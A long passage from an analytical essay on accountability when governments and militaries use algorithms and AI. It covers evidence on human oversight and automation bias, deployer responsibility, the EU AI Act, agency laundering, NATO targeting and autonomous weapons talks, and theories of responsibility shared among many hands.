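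Yet the professionals followed neither model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. So reviewers can ignore much of what a system recommends and still pass on its bias, because small influences in the same direction add up over many decisions. An agency can't cite its officials' frequent disagreement with a biased model as proof that they are protecting claimants from it.

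The researchers interviewed 13 participants afterwards. These professionals saw their job as representing their employer and wouldn't challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted to know when they should override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. The European Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), concludes that organisations need to monitor the results of AI-assisted decisions instead of relying on individual overseers.

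### Overrides at work

American judges who receive risk scores often override them, mostly to detain defendants recommended for release. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviews evidence of this from several jurisdictions. Judges also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. *Man and machine* describes a similar pattern in sentencing, where a defendant's race, age, employment and marital status predict when a judge will depart from the advice.

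But judges differ, and *Man and machine* also cites research from 2025 in which some outperformed the algorithm. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges saw a pretrial risk score in some cases and not in others. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported in 2024 that the score did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, but they estimated that replacing the judges with the score would have made the decisions worse. That is the reverse of what Green and Chen found with members of the public, perhaps because a judge in a courtroom learns things about a defendant that aren't in the score.

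Elsewhere, overrides are very rare. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. This could mean that the software was very accurate or that clerks were reluctant to disagree with it. The clerks' explanations suggest reluctance, as they mentioned a lack of time, fear of their supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

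Human reviewers can trust an algorithm far more than they should. Green cites an evaluation of live facial recognition in London in which police officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

The best evidence that reviewers can correct errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff at a child abuse hotline see a risk score for the family in each call. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to show the wrong score for some families. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) compared the scores shown with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could judge the risk without the score, which an official who sees only a score cannot do.

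### Attention, time, authority and information

A reviewer can fail to correct an error because the system warns them too late, as well as because they weren't paying attention, which is the usual explanation. Both happened in the 2018 accident in Arizona, when an Uber test car hit a pedestrian. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, and its operator looked down about six seconds before the collision. Chiodo and colleagues, drawing on the official investigation, report that the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision and spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her, because nobody had programmed it to recognise a jaywalker. It warned the operator with 0.2 seconds left, which is roughly human reaction time. An operator who was watching the road might have braked, so the inattention mattered, but the warning came too late for an operator who relied on it.

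The operator was responsible for watching the road, but Uber's engineers decided when the warning would sound. Responsibility is divided the same way in an office. An official who misses an error bears some of the blame if a conscientious official in the same position would have caught it. Otherwise, the question is whether responsibility lies with whoever set the caseload, the rules on overrides or the contents of the screen.

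Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of answer the system marked badly, or concentrating on borderline cases. A reviewer can make this change without anyone's permission, but it leaves some cases unchecked, and those decisions may then legally count as automated. The reviewer cannot solve this problem because it comes from the staffing budget.

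A reviewer may have the authority to override a system's recommendation but not feel able to use it. The EDPS notes that operators fear the consequences of rejecting a recommendation that later proves correct. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that performance targets and hierarchy can make it rational to defer to the system, and that people get worse at spotting errors as they get used to it. Managers who punish wrong overrides but not wrong approvals share responsibility for the approvals that follow.

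Sometimes human reviewers have no power to change anything. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out that the group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

Limiting a reviewer's options can make decisions more accurate but leave the reviewer feeling less responsible. The 274 participants in *Don't blame me* each oversaw ten drone flights and had seven seconds to choose an emergency action. An AI system left them six, four, two or one options, depending on their group, and in the first nine flights the correct option was always among them. Participants with a single option made the most accurate decisions. The final flight crashed whatever anyone did, and afterwards the single-option group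 felt the least responsible. People with two options felt as responsible as those with six, but were no more accurate than them.

The restriction therefore improved decisions only where it also made people feel less responsible. Participants with one option didn't compensate by holding the system's developer more responsible. They could formally reject the single option, but did so in only about 3% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. An official who can only approve a refusal or leave the claimant waiting indefinitely has much the same choice.

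Even a reviewer with plenty of time and authority needs evidence that doesn't come from the system, and needs to see the right cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory study of AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If an agency sends officials only the cases in which the software reports low confidence, they will never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. The study covered one task and one model and did not test any reviewers. Its reasoning still applies to any agency that selects cases for review, and whoever sets the selection rule is responsible for what reviewers don't see because of it.

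Assigning someone to monitor a system doesn't ensure that they will stay attentive. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. An agency that knows this and still relies on one person to stay alert all day should expect that safeguard to fail. The person may still be at fault for watching a video on duty, but not for being unable to concentrate for eight hours.

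### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, while others insist on human discretion or "meaningful" oversight. He argues that most evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the belief that they can makes it easier for governments to adopt systems that nobody should trust.

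Green's main example is the Wisconsin case about COMPAS. The state's supreme court let judges use the tool in sentencing as long as they also used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. He argues that there is no reason to use scores if they aren't allowed to change any sentences, and that if they are allowed to, the court should have asked whether they were good enough.

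Green also argues that oversight rules shift blame onto frontline staff. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the three companies behind the system blamed the people who operated it. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the detectives, because they chose to use the system.

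Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing both the algorithm and the planned human review. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, he would ban outright. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
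|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides mostly or entirely alone | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

The agency would also have to show that its reviewers can do their job. It would run experiments, first with laypeople and then with its own staff, and keep monitoring overrides after launch. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green bases this step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

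This would have forced the benefits agency to find out what share of wrongly flagged claims its officials clear. In the invented example of the two thresholds, that share determined whether the setting with a reviewer refused more eligible people than the one without. Talia Gillis makes a compatible proposal in ECGI's *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (2022). She observes that regulators require a human decision-maker but test the algorithm as if it acted alone, and argues that they should assess the two together. In a formal model she developed with two colleagues, removing protected characteristics such as race from an algorithm can increase disparities if the person using it is biased, an effect that an agency would miss if it tested only the algorithm.

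One weakness in Green's case is the evidence about reviewers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes the field's empirical work for consisting mostly of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Many participants in such studies have no independent knowledge of the case, so they are bound to look worse than the hotline staff in Allegheny County. Green mentions the Allegheny result but gives it little weight. He could reply that this is a reason for each agency to test its own reviewers, as he proposes. That reply seems right, but it undercuts his presumption that oversight is ineffective until an agency proves otherwise.

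Green's proposal also makes human decisions the default in doubtful cases, and unaided people make many mistakes. If approval takes two years, claimants live with those mistakes in the meantime. He answers that an agency can improve its work in other ways while it waits, though an agency short of money may not.

Public approval could also legitimise a bad system more effectively than a reviewer does. Green warns that better human oversight would make it harder for critics to argue against unjust algorithms, and the same must be true of a favourable vote by a city council. Benefit claimants are unlikely to have much influence on such a vote, and Green concedes that getting the public to participate effectively is an unsolved problem. Still, a vote identifies the people who accepted the system, and they can be asked for their reasons.

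Review also has purposes other than accuracy. A claimant may want someone to listen to an explanation that fits none of the standard categories, even if officials who listen make slightly more errors on average. Green accepts that some decisions need this kind of judgment and would keep algorithms out of many of them. But his evidence is mostly about errors and bias, so it is little help in judging whether a hearing is valuable in itself.

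### Approving an agent's steps

So far the reviewer has had one output to check. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its scoring software with an AI agent that handles each claim in 40 steps, such as opening records, comparing them, writing to an employer, updating the file and sending a letter. To keep a human in control, the agency requires an official to approve every step. With six minutes per claim, the official has nine seconds per step.

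Small error rates also add up across steps. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about a third of claims will contain at least one error. If the official catches 30% of the faulty steps, about a quarter of claims will still contain an uncaught error. To reduce that to one claim in a hundred, the official would have to catch about 97.5% of the faulty steps. But because 99 in every 100 steps are correct, the official would spend nearly all day approving correct steps, and people lose attention doing that kind of work.

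More time would help, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because some errors can only be found by comparing several steps. The agent might import a payment from the tax record at step 12, import the same payment from the employer's reply at step 19, and add up the claimant's income at step 30. Each action looks correct by itself. To notice that the payment was counted twice, the official has to remember both imports when checking the total. An official who follows the agent that closely is more or less redoing the claim, so the agent no longer saves work.

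Forty approvals also leave a misleading record. The interaction looks involved, with a person making a choice at every stage, but it may have been trivial monitoring repeated 40 times. After a wrongful refusal, the log would still show that the official approved every stage.

An alternative is to ask for approval only where a mistake would be hard to undo. The agent could read records freely but would need an official's consent before sending a refusal or changing data that other agencies use. If a claim has three such steps and the official has six minutes to review it, each step would get two minutes, enough for a quick look at the evidence behind it. But someone has to decide beforehand which steps need approval, and an error in any other step will reach an official only if it shows up later in one of those three.

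## When responsibility rests on the decision to deploy

Whoever decides which of an AI agent's steps need approval accepts in advance that errors in the other steps may reach claimants. People who defend automated decisions without a reviewer rely on this kind of acceptance. They argue that whoever chooses to use a system for a particular purpose, knowing its error rate and limits, is responsible for its foreseeable errors, even if nobody reviews the individual case.

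Suppose a manager at the benefits agency adopts setting B from the earlier example, which has no reviewer and refuses 980 of 98,000 eligible claimants a year. The manager has seen that figure and could have left the work to officials. The manager can't name any of the 980, but chose a process that was bound to wrongly refuse about that many people. On this argument, that is enough to make the manager answerable for each of those refusals.

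People already reason this way about simpler devices. In 1967 an Iowa couple rigged a shotgun in an empty farmhouse to fire when someone opened the bedroom door. It shot a man who had broken in to look for old bottles, and in 1971 the state's supreme court upheld an award of damages against the couple. They weren't in the house and had no idea who would open the door. They wanted to hurt an intruder, whereas the agency's manager would prefer no errors, but the case still shows that someone can be responsible for what a device does to a stranger in their absence.

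Whether the manager is also to blame depends partly on how well officials did the job before. If they used to refuse 2% of eligible people, or 1,960 a year, the manager has halved the number and deserves some credit, but still owes the remaining 980 an explanation and a quick way to get their money. If officials wrongly refused only 500, the manager has accepted 480 more wrongful refusals to save money, and blame is much more plausible.

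Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, also wants accountability to begin with the people who authorise and buy a system. He calls it an "oversight fallacy" to rely on someone reviewing results when other people set the system's objectives long before. He separates administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as failing to decide openly how much fairness to give up for efficiency. At the benefits agency, the manager would answer for an inaccurate score, and the minister for the view that savings justify 980 wrongful refusals. The choice of cut-off is both administrative and political, which may be why a minister can so easily treat it as a technical detail.

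### Errors the deployer did not expect

Suppose that a year after launch, the tax authority changes how it reports certain payments, and the software starts counting them twice. The manager could not have predicted this specific fault, but anyone who connects software to another agency's records can expect those records to change at some point and can watch for the effects.

Setting B normally refuses about 42 claims a week. If the fault raises that to 400, a manager who reads the weekly figures will notice at once and will soon have no excuse for leaving the software on. If it adds two refusals a week, all among people with one uncommon type of payment, the total will look normal and only complaints or a detailed audit will reveal the problem. The deployer becomes culpable roughly when a careful deployer would have found the error. The deployment argument does not justify blaming the deployer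 for harm before then, although Baum, Kiener and colleagues would still expect the deployer to explain what happened.

Systems that keep changing make this harder. Santoro imagines a city that buys a platform to coordinate traffic, energy, policing and budgets, and later authorises an update that lets the platform set its own intermediate goals. Investment shifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well, and patrols concentrate where earlier patrols recorded the most crime. Nothing has malfunctioned, but no official can fully explain how the software traded one aim against another. Any error rate the city measured at launch was for the system as it was before the update. Santoro would have the city decide in advance which conditions trigger a review or an automatic pause. In effect, a deployer who lets a system change has to keep deciding whether to deploy it.

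A supplier that conceals a defect takes over much of the responsibility. Suppose it told the agency that the software wrongly refuses 1% of eligible people when its own tests showed 4%. The manager accepted 980 wrongful refusals but unknowingly caused another 2,940. The supplier should answer for the additional 2,940, provided that the agency asked sensible questions. An agency that never requested the test results, or signed a contract allowing the supplier to withhold them, has a weaker excuse. It could also have run the software on 2,000 old claims from people it knew to be eligible, where about 80 refusals instead of the expected 20 would have been hard to miss.

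If the minister orders the manager to install the software, the deployment decision is mostly the minister's. But the manager may understand the software's errors and have no authority to refuse, while the minister has the authority but doesn't know about the errors. In that case, neither meets the tracing condition. The manager can fix this by telling the minister in writing that the software will refuse about 980 eligible people a year, after which the minister can't plead ignorance. The manager is still responsible for whatever the order left open, such as how clearly the refusal letter explains the right to appeal, and for obeying the order if it was plainly unlawful.

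### When the law treats a computer's decision as an official's

Administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, provides separate reasons to identify who made a decision. A statute usually gives a power to a particular office-holder. If somebody else uses it, or nobody does, a court may find the decision invalid.

Since about 2001, Australia has dealt with this by attributing the computer's output to the office-holder. Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, found 35 federal acts and orders that do so, on subjects including social security, migration and patents. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act is typical. It lets the Secretary, who heads the department, arrange for computer programs to make any decision the Secretary may make under social security law. Each of these decisions "is taken to be a decision made by the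 Secretary".

Such a clause has a respectable purpose. According to the government's explanatory memorandum for a similar provision on paid parental leave, the provision was meant to ensure that people could have a computer-generated decision reviewed. Without it, the department might argue that there was no decision to challenge. But lawyers disagree about how well such clauses work. Jobberns and Guihot cite Melissa Perry, an Australian judge, who asks whether a computer can make a decision at all and, if it can't, whether the decision-maker is the Secretary, the computer or the programmer.

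Jobberns and Guihot also object to the breadth of these clauses, which cover discretionary decisions as well as mechanical ones. They graded parliament's discussion of each clause from 1 (none) to 3 (some real debate) and found that most clauses had passed with little or no discussion. Thirteen of the bills were omnibus bills, which bundle many unrelated changes. Members who approved the early clauses were thinking of fairly basic programs, but the same words now authorise machine learning.

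The clause is partly a fiction about who is responsible, since the Secretary never considered the claim. But it also requires the Secretary to arrange for the program's use and keep it under the Secretary's control, which are real tasks. The deployment argument fits a Secretary who approved the software after studying its errors. If a predecessor approved it fifteen years ago and nobody has looked at it since, the clause does little more than identify someone to sue.

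In March, Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel updated its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) for officials who request new legislation. The note requires express legislative authority for any system that makes an administrative decision under legislation. The authorising provision must define the decisions it covers and nominate a person, by position, who has ultimate responsibility for them. This will usually be the minister or a senior official. But if the agency is a legal person in its own right, it can be the nominee, which defeats much of the purpose of naming a human being.

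The note is guidance for drafters and doesn't have the force of law. It counts software that recommends a decision as automated decision-making, but requires express authority only for software that makes one. An agency without a suitable statute therefore has a reason to avoid this requirement by having an official click "refuse" at the end of the process, just as Article 22 of the GDPR gives European agencies a reason to do so.

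### Authority to automate and judgment in a case

An official who has discretion must use it. Lawyers say an official who instead follows a rigid policy "fetters" the discretion, and a court can set the decision aside. In a leading British case from 1970, a ministry could give firms grants towards new equipment but refused to pay for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal and allowed the ministry to have such a policy, even a precise one, as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

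A program that applies the same cut-off to everyone doesn't take account of what an individual applicant has to say. Whether that is unlawful depends on what the statute requires. If the statute gives housing benefit to anyone with an income below £2,000 a month, the agency has no discretion to fetter, and the woman's complaint is only that the agency got her income wrong. If the statute lets the agency accept a late form "for good reason", and the software adds points to the score for every late form, nobody has considered the applicants' reasons. The Australian guidance lists other decisions that need judgment, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person or has made reasonable efforts. OPC warns officials that Senate committees will check whether a system applies fixed criteria where each case should be decided on its merits.

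The American law professor Cary Coglianese is less worried, arguing that existing US administrative law can accommodate most automation because agencies have always relied on machines. An official who fines a food company for storing perishable food too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could justify an algorithm by describing its purpose and data and showing that it does the job at least as well as the officials it replaces. American judges tend to defer to agencies on such technical questions. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended a different kind of deference, to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but that should not affect his argument much.

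Coglianese adds that automation can make government more democratic. Thousands of officials may shirk, take bribes or substitute their own preferences for the legislature's. Software can't be bribed, and someone has to specify its objective precisely before it can run.

This is convincing where the software can be tested against a fact, such as income. But agencies have no independent measure of whether a person made reasonable efforts to find work. They can only compare the software with officials' past decisions, including any prejudices those officials had. Even for plain facts, a general accuracy test might miss a thermometer that reads too high in one brand of fridge, just as it might miss the duplicate payments. Coglianese himself thinks that automated government may lack empathy, and wants agencies to keep letting people speak to a human who will acknowledge their situation.

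A more basic objection is that authorising automated decisions is different from judging a particular case. Parliament can authorise the software and the Secretary can switch it on without anyone having judged that this woman should go without housing benefit. If she asks why the agency refused her, an honest manager would answer that the agency accepts a 1% rate of wrongful refusals. That explains why the agency uses the software, but it isn't a reason for refusing her.

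How much it matters that nobody considered a person's case individually depends on what the law entitles her to. Dutch drivers receive speeding fines that nobody has considered individually, and few people think that issuing them requires judgment. Where the law sets a fixed rule, she is entitled to have it applied correctly, and it may be enough for the deployer to answer for the error rate and correct mistakes quickly. If the law instead entitles her to have somebody weigh her circumstances, the decision to deploy can't replace that, because the deployer made it before there were any circumstances to weigh. A legislature can remove this entitlement by replacing discretion with a rule, as the Netherlands did for student grants, but it should do so openly and not leave the change to a purchasing department.

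### What the AI Act requires of deployers

Articles 26 and 27 of the EU's AI Act turn part of the deployment argument into legal duties. Most of the duties Article 26 places on deployers of high-risk systems correspond to something the provider must do first.

| Subject | The provider | The deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and limits | Tests the system and states its accuracy and known risks in the instructions | Uses the system as the instructions direct |
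| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
| Data | Answers for the quality of the training data | Ensures that the input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Faults after launch | Monitors the product and corrects it | Monitors its own use, suspends the system if it appears dangerous, and reports serious incidents |
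| Records | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |

The deployer must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system. It covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups this is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system and what will happen if things go wrong. It must then notify the regulator of the results. A manager who has done this properly would find it hard to claim later that nobody had considered wrongful refusals. But the article sets no level of risk at which the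 deployer must abandon the plan, so an agency could record that 980 eligible people will lose their benefit and still deploy the system.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or adapts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk purpose. If the agency moves an adjustable cut-off in the supplier's software from 70 to 80, it probably remains a deployer. If it rewrites the scoring so that the supplier's tests no longer apply, it probably becomes the provider and takes on the duties in the middle column.

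The woman's claim could still fail against both the supplier and the agency. The supplier can say that its software correctly added up the figures it received. The agency can say that it doesn't control the tax record, and Article 26 makes it responsible only for input data it controls. The tax authority, which made the mistake, may be neither a provider nor a deployer of this system. The AI Act also doesn't entitle her to compensation. As with Article 14, the duties for stand-alone systems will not apply until December 2027.

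### Agency laundering

An organisation can also use a system to distance itself from its own choice. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, call this agency laundering, by analogy with criminals who mix illegal cash with a legitimate business's takings. They start from the view that being morally responsible for something means that others may demand your reasons for it. An organisation launders its agency if it

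1. is morally responsible for some matter,
2. gives a person, process or machine a causal role in it,
3. presents that person, process or machine as reliable, neutral or otherwise suitable,
4. thereby obscures how far its own actions caused the result, and
5. as a consequence, fails to give an adequate account of what happened.

One example from government is the Houston school district, which used software called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. EVAAS scores teachers on their students' test results. The scores all depend on one another, so checking one means recalculating them all, which is too expensive in practice. The district defended EVAAS by saying it reliably measured students' progress. But the American Statistical Association had pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on the scores such models use. A teacher who lost her job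 was told she was ineffective, when the software had mostly measured something other than her teaching. The district had chosen to treat students' progress as a measure of teaching, and defending the software's reliability drew attention away from that choice.

Delegating a decision to software isn't always laundering. Rubel and colleagues imagine a criminal justice agency that adopts a risk score because its staff's assessments have been arbitrary, and admits that the score has biases too. The agency has to account for its decision to deploy the score, and it has hidden nothing about that decision. By contrast, a company that says nobody could have predicted what its learning machine would do may be using the idea of a responsibility gap to avoid explaining why it sold the machine untested.

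The go-between can also be human. A benefits agency fits the definition quite well if it sets the cut-off, allows officials six minutes per claim and then says that "an official made the decision". The Australian deeming clauses at least prevent the crudest version, in which the Secretary tells a court that the computer decided.

Rubel and colleagues leave open whether an organisation can launder its agency by accident. Their definition seems to allow it, and Houston's managers may have sincerely believed in their scores. "Laundering" is a harsh word for an honest mistake, but the teacher gets no better explanation if the managers were sincere.

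### From national policy to a bomb release

Military targeting is a useful comparison because the person who releases a weapon often knows very little about the target. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) describes NATO's targeting procedure, using its published doctrine and conversations with over fifty practitioners.

The process begins when the member states' representatives on the North Atlantic Council decide that a military intervention is necessary. They issue political guidance, often broad and vague, which includes objectives, restrictions and the general sets of targets that forces may attack. A joint force commander turns this guidance into military objectives and tasks. Rules of engagement, which govern when and how troops may use force, apply throughout, and individual countries can place extra restrictions on their own troops.

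Staff then look for specific targets that would serve the commander's objectives. They analyse, vet, validate and nominate each one, then rank it on a list. Only after that do they work out which weapon or non-lethal measure would suit it best. By one estimate Ekelhof gives, intelligence staff do 85 to 90% of targeting work.

In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ekelhof describes the end of the process. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already approved the target. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians and a recommended type of bomb. The pilot flies to within range without seeing the compound. The bomb's computer suggests when to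 release it, the pilot presses a switch, and satellite signals guide the bomb to the coordinates. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or considers whether the attack is lawful. Because the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not need to ask for permission in flight.

Ekelhof argues that when a person presses a button on a computer's cue, control of the operation is distributed among many people. Some campaigners would say that this person isn't in control of the weapon, but Ekelhof thinks the right question is probably whether the military organisation as a whole controls its important targeting decisions. This seems right, but the organisation can fail too. Ekelhof quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff who lose sight of their objectives can fall into "blind target servicing".

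The pilot resembles the benefits official who clicks "refuse" on a score of 74. But other people have examined this particular compound, and the pilot has good reason to rely on them, whereas nobody has examined the woman's claim. A late button press matters less when somebody at an earlier level has looked at the case.

An autonomous weapon picks its target after launch, so people approve only a type of target in a given area and period, for example any radar vehicle within ten square kilometres over the next hour. No one will have checked the particular vehicle it hits. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that such weapons could still be lawful in many situations if states followed steps like NATO's and people continued to decide when and how to use them under the conditions at the time. This is the argument that responsibility rests on the decision to deploy, applied to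 weapons. Requiring a person to authorise each attack would keep humans in control, but the Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* objects that it would lose the speed that makes these weapons attractive.

### Human judgment and the commander's responsibility

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". The United States has never adopted "meaningful human control" as its standard. American officials have explained that the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon, the mission and the surroundings, and that exercising judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander can do so by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

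The directive requires the military to test these weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use in the field. If a weapon cannot finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator for instructions. These are sensible conditions for a deployment decision. But the word "appropriate" sets no minimum level of human judgment, so it would be hard to show that a commander had exercised too little.

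The law of war requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose means that limit harm to civilians, and to refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Suppose that in desert tests a weapon mistook 2% of civilian lorries for radar vehicles. A commander who sends it into similar desert, far from any road, may have met these duties. If the commander sends it into a town on market day, the 2% figure no longer applies, and the commander should know that. The commander therefore has to judge the weapon and the place together, as a benefits manager should judge the software together with the claimants it will score.

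Criminal responsibility is narrower. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders can be guilty of their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps. But that rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and a weapon can't commit one. Prosecutors would have to rely on the commander's own decision to launch, and for most war crimes the court requires intent and knowledge. A commander who took a careless risk with an unreliable weapon might therefore escape conviction, although the state would still be responsible under international law for what its armed forces did. This is a gap in criminal punishment, but someone may still be morally responsible.

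### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. According to a UN transcript, an expert group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. In March 2026, ThePrint reported that the group's draft text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", which combines wording from the American standard and its main rival.

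The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The US preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Most participating governments disagreed, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Red Cross also wanted one and expressed regret that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026).

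The expert group has two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. The states will not decide whether the text is to be legally binding until the drafting is finished.

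## How responsibility is divided among many contributors

In a targeting staff or a benefits agency, almost everyone supplies part of a decision and can point to someone who supplied another part. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. Governments usually respond by blaming either the person at the top or everyone at once, and Thompson thinks both responses distort what responsibility is. He applies the familiar conditions of control and knowledge to people in office, so that an official is responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it, unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

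Thompson tests them against the excuses officials give. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of student notes on the article, these include "someone else would have done it", "it's not my job", "I didn't know" and "I was under pressure". The excuse that someone else would have done it is weak on its own, because it would clear both of two officials who would each have refused the housing benefit claim. It is stronger when the replacement would have done something worse.

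Ignorance is a better excuse, but Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that it has limits, because some kinds of fault are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them. Skipped checks are surely one of these faults when each claim gets six minutes.

### The whole, the top, everyone or each

In *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), Mark Bovens distinguishes four ways to assign responsibility in an organisation. The organisation can answer as if it were a person, its head can answer for everybody, all its members can answer together, or each member can answer for their own part.

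Holding the agency responsible as a whole helps the woman, because the agency has the money to pay her. Thompson accepts this but objects to stopping there. The organisation's members, careful and careless alike, still bear many of the consequences, and individuals have to carry out any reforms. Holding the head responsible is quick, but leaders who "take responsibility" usually suffer little for it, and the gesture often ends the search for anyone else responsible. If all members are held responsible together, an official who reported the duplicate payments counts as just as guilty as one who ignored them.

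The remaining option is to hold each person responsible for their own part, which is the fairest approach but takes the most work. Even after an investigator has found every individual mistake, the harm may be far larger than the mistakes combined. Thompson accepts this limit and proposes making particular people responsible for the organisation's design in future. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to blame individuals and writing instead of a "failure of imagination". He argues that nobody can redesign a job without knowing what the person in it did and what else they could have done, even if nobody wants to punish them.

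Thompson might have the benefits agency name one manager to check each month whom the software refuses and to recommend changes. If the manager neglects this, everyone will know whom to blame. Thompson admits that it is ironic to solve a problem of many hands by adding more hands. The manager also needs enough independence and information to do the job, and without them would only be there to take the blame.

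### Bugs, scapegoats and crumple zones

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to software. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which applies her argument to machine learning, lists her four barriers to accountability: many hands, the belief that bugs are unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies owning software without accepting liability for it. A supplier could use all four against the woman whose claim scored 74, arguing that several teams wrote the program, that every program has bugs, that the computer flagged her, and that the contract protects the supplier's code while leaving the losses with the agency.

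Nobody writes large programs without errors, but a supplier that says bugs are inevitable has admitted that it could foresee them.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame for a failure often falls on the nearest human, even when that person had little control over it. She called this a "moral crumple zone" because the person shields the system and the people who built it from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, apply the term to operators whom designers keep in the loop to deal with unexpected events, even though the operators may be unable to deal with them.

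A person in the crumple zone may still be at fault. The operator of the Uber test car in Arizona had looked away from the road, and Detroit's detectives may well have been sloppy. The term fits because they were blamed for more than they controlled.

Public expectations may add to the pressure on these people. In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, a survey experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), citizens thought it more legitimate for the officials who operate an AI system to answer for it than for its developers to do so. This is sensible if answering means explaining a decision, because officials work for the public and developers usually don't, but less so if the official can't explain the score and takes the blame anyway.

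To tell whether an official is in a crumple zone, one has to know how much the official contributed. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to measure this.

### Counting the changes needed

A simple test of causation asks whether the outcome would have happened without the act. This fails when a candidate wins an election 11–0, because no single vote made a difference. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore count how many other things would have to change before it did. If an act is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

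1/(k + 1),

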